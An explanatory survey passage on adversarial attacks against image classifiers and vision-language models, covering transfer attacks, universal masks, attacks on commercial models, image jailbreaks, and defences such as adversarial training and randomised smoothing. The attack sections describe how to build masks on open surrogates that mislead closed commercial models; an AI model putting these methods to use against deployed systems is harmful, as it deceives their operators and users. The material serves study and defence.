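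An attacker can vary the picture instead of the model. Averaging the gradient over resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies makes the mask depend less on how one surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 30 transfer attacks, the best untargeted attack applies many such changes to each picture. Combining it with several surrogates gave the highest average success rate of any pair of methods, 78.5%. The best targeted attack fine-tunes a single surrogate into many variants.

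### One mask for many pictures

A universal mask is a single array of changes that fools a model on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others built such masks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), using their earlier DeepFool attack:

1. Start with a blank mask and add it to the first training picture.
2. If the model still gives its original label, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters it, and add that change to the mask.
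3. If the mask now exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Move on to the next picture, and go through the whole set several times until the mask fools the model on enough of them.

A simpler version averages the input gradient over a batch of pictures and adjusts the mask in the direction of the average. This is much like ordinary training, except that the mask changes and the weights stay fixed. A single mask has to work for many pictures, including ones the attacker did not use.

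Apart from clipping, adding the same mask δ to every picture has the same effect as changing the biases in the network's first layer. That layer computes W₁x + b from a picture x. With the mask, it computes W₁(x + δ) + b, which equals W₁x + (b + W₁δ), so the biases change by W₁δ. The attacker is in effect training those biases to raise the loss, with a limit on how far they can move.

When the researchers tested universal masks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the label changed on more than 90% of them for some networks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, reports that masks with a norm of around 4% of the picture's typically change the label on about 80% of pictures. People can often see changes of that size, but only faintly. The survey also reports that universal masks often transfer well between networks, so one mask can work on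 pictures and models that the attacker never used.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes one mask for each class by a quick approximate method. Masks made on ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, fooled other networks on 33% to 49% of pictures. Random noise fooled networks on only 8% to 10%.

### Using a surrogate to save queries

An attacker who can also query the target can use the surrogate's gradient as a first guess and improve it with the queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) estimates the target's gradient by measuring slopes along random directions tilted towards the surrogate's gradient. The amount of tilt depends on the cosine between the two gradients, which a few extra queries can estimate.

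They ran untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. The average number of queries in successful attacks fell by about 43% to 44%:

| Target | Random directions only | With the surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 935 | 521 |
| ResNet-50 | 809 | 452 |

Success rates were at least 97.7% in every case. Relying too much on the surrogate can increase the number of queries needed. With the tilt fixed at a high value, the attack on VGG-16 needed 1,075 queries, more than with no surrogate. The surrogate's gradient was most useful early in the attack.

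Suya and colleagues considered a similar idea but did not pursue it, because the gradients of their surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular. The formula of Cheng and colleagues suggests that this may have been too pessimistic. For Inception-v3 and 50 random directions per step, the formula gives the surrogate's gradient no weight only if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is below about 0.002. Above about 0.019 (an angle of 88.9 degrees), it uses the surrogate's gradient alone. However, Cheng and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

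Suya and colleagues instead started the query attack from the surrogate's finished mask. Some of these masks work immediately, and most of the others still bring the picture closer to the boundary. For targeted attacks on ordinary networks, this reduced one query method's average number of queries per success from 1,610 to 282 on MNIST, and from 44,354 to 30,089 on ImageNet.

Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ordinary surrogates reduced the same method's queries by only 4%. Adversarially trained surrogates reduced them by 20.5% and raised the share of masks that transferred directly from 10.1% to 40.7%. But these surrogates did worse against an ordinary target, so the attacker has to guess how the developers trained the hidden model.

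### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text, and the companies behind the best-known commercial ones keep the weights secret. Recent studies use open models to make masks meant to make a commercial model describe a different picture, chosen in advance. This is a form of targeted transfer, which rarely worked between image classifiers in 2016.

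Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five open surrogates and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a judge model gave the descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1. They tested five commercial models in August 2026, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each:

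| Commercial model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

In tests on six slightly older commercial models, two other published attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. A tester who had tried only those two would have wrongly concluded that masks from open models do not transfer. In a smaller test on the same six models, compressing the altered pictures as JPEG files lowered the new attack's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best of six such defences lowered it to 58.7%.

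Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made the masks without querying the target models. An older attack that used one surrogate succeeded on 0% to 4% of pictures, and two older attacks that used several succeeded on 0% to 7%, so adding surrogates is not enough by itself.

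The two studies' success rates are not comparable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted a similarity of 0.3 as a success and used only 100 pairs of pictures. Both studies also ran the same earlier attack, FOA, against two of the same models. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, FOA succeeded on 84% of pictures in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study and 34% in the study by Jia and colleagues. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 20% and 47%, respectively. A looser threshold could explain the higher rate on Gemini but not the lower rate on Claude. The choice of surrogates and pictures must also matter a great deal, and a single success rate is a poor measure of how vulnerable a commercial model is.

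In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o using two surrogates separately succeeded on about 13% and 16% of attempts, while using both together succeeded on about 41%. Adding two more surrogates raised this only to about 45%. The paper suggests that part of the success comes from similarities between image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Masks that worked on 82% of attempts against a CLIP encoder worked on 39% to 52% against three others.

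Masks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests models on matching pictures with captions. Masks made on an open model called ALBEF disrupted a CLIP model in 62% to 70% of cases, but masks made on the CLIP model disrupted ALBEF in only 32% to 50%.

### Image attacks that did not transfer

Transfer has mostly failed for a more ambitious attack, the image jailbreak, which is a picture meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. A universal image jailbreak is meant to work for any request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 open models and reports no universal image jailbreak that transferred broadly. Jailbreaks transferred with partial success between models that started from identical weights and differed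 only in some later training. Changing how the developers connected the image encoder to the language model was enough to prevent transfer.

Text jailbreaks can transfer between models from the same family. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that a single text attack succeeded on other models at rates from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models that share a language component. According to the paper, text jailbreaks can transfer because all these models take the same words as input, while an image jailbreak works through internal representations that differ from model to model.

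Masks that change a picture's description also work through internal representations, but they transfer between models, possibly because they only have to change what the image encoder detects, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions have a lot in common. An image jailbreak also has to control what the language model does with that information. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a commercial model will describe altered pictures correctly.

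### What downloadable weights change

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its exact input gradient without sending queries that a service could count or log. An attacker can then use the gradient to make a mask and apply it to that model or try it on a closed one.

A surrogate for a closed model can be much less capable than its target. Jia and colleagues used five surrogates, including two CLIP encoders from 2021 and a vision-language model with about one billion weights. A surrogate's gradient needs to point in a direction similar enough to that of the target's gradient, which benchmark scores do not measure.

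Defences that depend on running a service don't protect the open models themselves. A developer cannot limit queries to a copy on someone else's computer or add noise to its answers, and a mask that works on one copy works on every identical copy. Any protection has to be in the weights, so it has to come from training.

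## Training a model to resist the mask

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training picture but ignores how fast the loss rises when the picture changes slightly. One fix is to add the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that training keeps the gradient small as well as the loss. The other is to train the model on pictures with masks added. For small budgets, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

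### From masked pictures to a gradient penalty

Suppose each training step uses a picture x and a copy with the best first-order mask δ of size ε, and averages the two losses:

½ × loss(x) + ½ × loss(x + δ)

To first order, loss(x + δ) is loss(x) + ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the input gradient. Substituting this gives

loss(x) + (ε/2) × ‖g‖

Training on masked copies is therefore roughly the same as adding a penalty on the gradient's size, measured by the L1 norm for sign masks and the L2 norm for L2 masks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate the L2 version with double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise. It is called double backpropagation because the software backpropagates once to get the input gradient, then backpropagates through that calculation to find how each weight affects the gradient's size.

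In the four-pixel model, the gradient's L1 norm is 3.02. With a budget of 0.01, adding a masked copy raises the average loss by 0.0155, and the penalty is 0.0151. With a budget of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.190 and the penalty is 0.151. The gap is wider because the penalty leaves out the curvature of the loss.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested this equivalence by training CIFAR-10 networks with several robustness methods. At equal strengths, each penalty and the matching kind of mask gave almost the same gradient sizes, accuracy and vulnerability. The choice of norm mattered little after rescaling, so training against one kind of mask also protected against the other. However, the test masks were very small, and a penalty controls the slope only at the clean picture.

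A penalty on the weights is a poor substitute for either method, even though the weights of a linear model are the gradient of its score. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the difference for logistic regression. If the correct label is 1, the worst sign mask lowers the score s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises

log(1 + e^−(s − ε‖w‖₁))

Adversarial training puts the weights' norm inside the loss function, so the norm matters less when the model is confident. With a budget of 0.1, the mask raises the four-pixel model's loss by 0.380 when the score is 0.5, but by only 0.022 when the score is 4. An ordinary weight penalty of 0.1 × ‖w‖₁ adds 0.8 in both cases. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training worked well on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, while even a coefficient of 0.0025 for a weight penalty on the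 first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

### A small gradient is not enough

Dividing all the weights and the bias of the four-pixel model by 10 makes its gradient much smaller but leaves it just as easy to fool:

| | Original model | Weights and bias divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.622 | 0.512 |
| L1 norm of the loss gradient | 3.02 | 0.39 |
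| Score after a sign mask of 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| Smallest L-infinity budget that flips the label | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Dividing the score by 10 does not move the decision boundary, which is where the score is zero. It only makes the second model less confident than the first. Multiplying the weights by 40 made the model too confident, which also shrank the loss gradient, this time to exactly zero.

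A gradient penalty can therefore reduce the gradient partly by making the model less confident. The ordinary loss limits this, since it rises from 0.474 to 0.668 in the example. A tester can avoid the problem by dividing the score by the dual norm of its gradient, because rescaling the model changes both by the same factor. For a deep network, this ratio is only a first-order estimate, so it cannot replace testing the model with an attack.

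### A loop inside a loop

Adversarial training usually means training on masks that the developer keeps rebuilding as the model changes. With PGD masks, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for K steps to build a mask for each picture.
3. Hold the finished masks fixed and compute the weight gradient on the masked pictures.
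4. Update the weights to lower the loss, then repeat with a new batch.

The inner loop searches for the worst masks for the current weights, and the outer loop searches for weights that perform well despite them. Training needs new masks as the weights change, because the network could learn to resist the old ones and still be vulnerable to others.

With K inner steps, each weight update takes K + 1 backward passes instead of one. Total computation rises by a slightly smaller factor because the inner passes do not need weight gradients. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a CIFAR-10 training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) timed the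 training of a small MNIST network. One pass through the training data took about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 seconds for each inner step, so 40 steps made training about 20 times slower.

### One-step masks in training

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using FGSM masks and averaging the clean and masked losses. For a maxout network on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, this training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did misclassify one, it still gave the wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%. Error on clean digits also fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a different rule for when to stop training reached about 0.78%.

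They also trained networks on random noise within the same limit. Networks trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with each pixel's change drawn evenly from −0.25 to 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. Random noise rarely contains the combinations of changes that fool a network.

The 17.9% figure is mainly of historical interest, because it measures error only under a one-step attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks robust to one-step attacks. They also found "label leaking", where a network does better on masked pictures than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to build the mask, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the mask's pattern. A high score on masked pictures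 then partly measures how well the network recognises the masks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail suddenly. The network seems to become robust, but at some point its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

It happens because FGSM tests only one point within the budget, chosen using the gradient at the clean picture. The network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by reshaping the loss so that this gradient leads to a harmless point. In the earlier two-pixel example, the loss has such a shape, so the FGSM mask is harmless but another mask within the same budget fools the model. Training on FGSM masks alone would never penalise that weakness.

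Johnson and Rim cite two remedies for the instability of one-step training. One starts FGSM from a random point and varies the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) in a cycle. The other penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the budget. In the two-pixel example, the margin's gradient is (1, 0.5) at the original picture and (0, −0.5) after both pixels rise by 0.05. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.45, so the penalty would be large. With either remedy, developers should run a short PGD attack on held-out pictures throughout training, because the FGSM results will not reveal the collapse.

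A slower kind of overfitting affects many-step training too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures. Stopping training early reduced the damage. More training data should also help, and the most robust recent networks use very large amounts of it.

### How robust the best networks are

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures. They trained their network on 300 million synthetic pictures from image generators, compared with 50,000 pictures in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

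MeanSparse seemed to raise the record to 75.28%. It takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds a step that removes small variations in the hidden values. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a stronger attack that uses a smooth approximation of this step lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Most or all of the apparent gain therefore came from making the gradient less useful to the attacker.

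Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from this leaderboard with ordinary ones. None was newer than 2024. The table gives the results for the most robust model in each category, all of which use MeanSparse, and the average loss of clean accuracy among models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture:

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under AutoAttack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
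|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |

The AutoAttack figures may be slightly too high, as the CIFAR-10 figure was. The drops in clean accuracy are also approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published work, where training methods differ. The best ordinary models of any architecture reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

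Larger models have done better on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used giant models and web-scale data. Their best network reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under L-infinity attack. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack, only about half a point more. The standard attack budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, which matters when comparing these figures with the CIFAR-10 record, even though they look close.

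### What more computing power could buy

Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far it could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays. They let B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are, since better pictures lower both.

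Researchers used the formula to balance network size and data better, and matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. But the formula predicts that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited realistic data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast chips available in 2024. The researchers' own record network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve about a billionfold. The prediction also assumes similar networks and training methods, so a better method could make it obsolete.

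Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself, because an attack can change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study, this was true of about 10% of the attacked pictures, so people also got only about 90% right. A budget of 8/255 can change what a tiny picture appears to show, particularly when the mask comes from a robust network, whose gradients follow visible features. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give some pictures labels that people would reject.

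Synthetic data may also inflate the benchmark records, so the networks may be less robust on new pictures than their scores suggest. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) compares synthetic training pictures with the test pictures. It reports that the test pictures with the closest matches benefit most, and that training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic pictures can give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

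### Training without input gradients

Adversarial training and gradient penalties both differentiate the loss with respect to the picture. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim showed that a network can gain some robustness without this step by using the values that ReLU removes during an ordinary forward pass.

Suppose a hidden layer has the values (2, −1) before ReLU and (2, 0) after it, a difference of (0, 1). The method passes this difference through the remaining layers, leaving out their ReLUs, to get a change in the logits. If the first logit equals the first hidden value and the second logit is three times the second hidden value, the logits are (2, 0) and the change is (0, 3). The method multiplies the change by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the logits, and penalises the network if the result no longer supports its original prediction. With a multiplier of 0.8, the logits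 become (2, 2.4), which would change the label. The penalty therefore trains the network to keep such changes small. The method still needs a backward pass to update the weights, but it doesn't need one to compute the gradient for the picture.

Passing the same differences back through the earlier layers gives directions in the picture itself. Johnson and Rim's MNIST network has seven of these directions, out of 784 dimensions. When they removed the seven from AutoAttack's masks, the attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%, so the network's forward pass contains a good deal of information about which changes will fool it.

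Training took 12.7 seconds for each pass through the data, slightly less than adversarial training with 3 steps and 8.7 times less than with 40. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with each L2 budget expressed as a fraction of the picture's own length:

| L2 budget | Ordinary training | New method | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
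| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At a budget of 0.10, Johnson and Rim's method recovers about three-quarters of the improvement from 40-step training. This is better evidence that the method works than the result they emphasise, which is that it matches adversarial training up to a budget of 0.02. The ordinary network is also within 0.4 percentage points of adversarial training up to that budget, so there is little robustness to gain. With an L-infinity budget of 0.15, the method's accuracy is only 12.6%, compared with 47.8% for 40-step training.

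The method weakens at larger budgets because the directions describe the network accurately only near the clean picture, and a larger mask switches more neurons on or off. Masks made on other networks did less damage than masks made on the defended network itself, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, so their results don't show whether the method would work on photographs.

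### Guarantees instead of attacks

If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower limit by proving that no mask within the budget can change the label. A simple certificate for the four-pixel model is that no L-infinity mask smaller than 0.0625 can bring its score to zero.

One approach for deep networks limits how much each layer can magnify a change. The product of these limits is a bound for the whole network. Dividing the top class's lead by the bound on how fast that lead can change gives a safe mask size. However, the product often greatly overstates how much the network can magnify a change. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, but the product of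 their limits is 100. Johnson and Rim note that training networks to satisfy such bounds constrains them more than robustness requires, which reduces what they can learn.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small mask shifts the centre of the noise slightly, so the distributions of noisy copies with and without the mask overlap heavily, and the share of copies with each label cannot change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label appears with probability p above one half, no mask with an L2 length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the returned label. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers masks up to length 0.58.

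The proof never uses the classifier's gradient, so gradient masking cannot undermine it. But p has to be estimated by sampling, which takes many forward passes per picture and leaves a small chance, set in advance, that the certificate is wrong. The classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures, which lowers its accuracy.

The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity masks. A full sign mask of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee covers this mask only if the classifier changes its label on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion, a rate too low to confirm by sampling. More noise would relax this requirement, but the picture would soon become unrecognisable. At the budgets in common use, developers therefore rely mostly on adversarial training and strong attacks, without a proof that no better attack exists.
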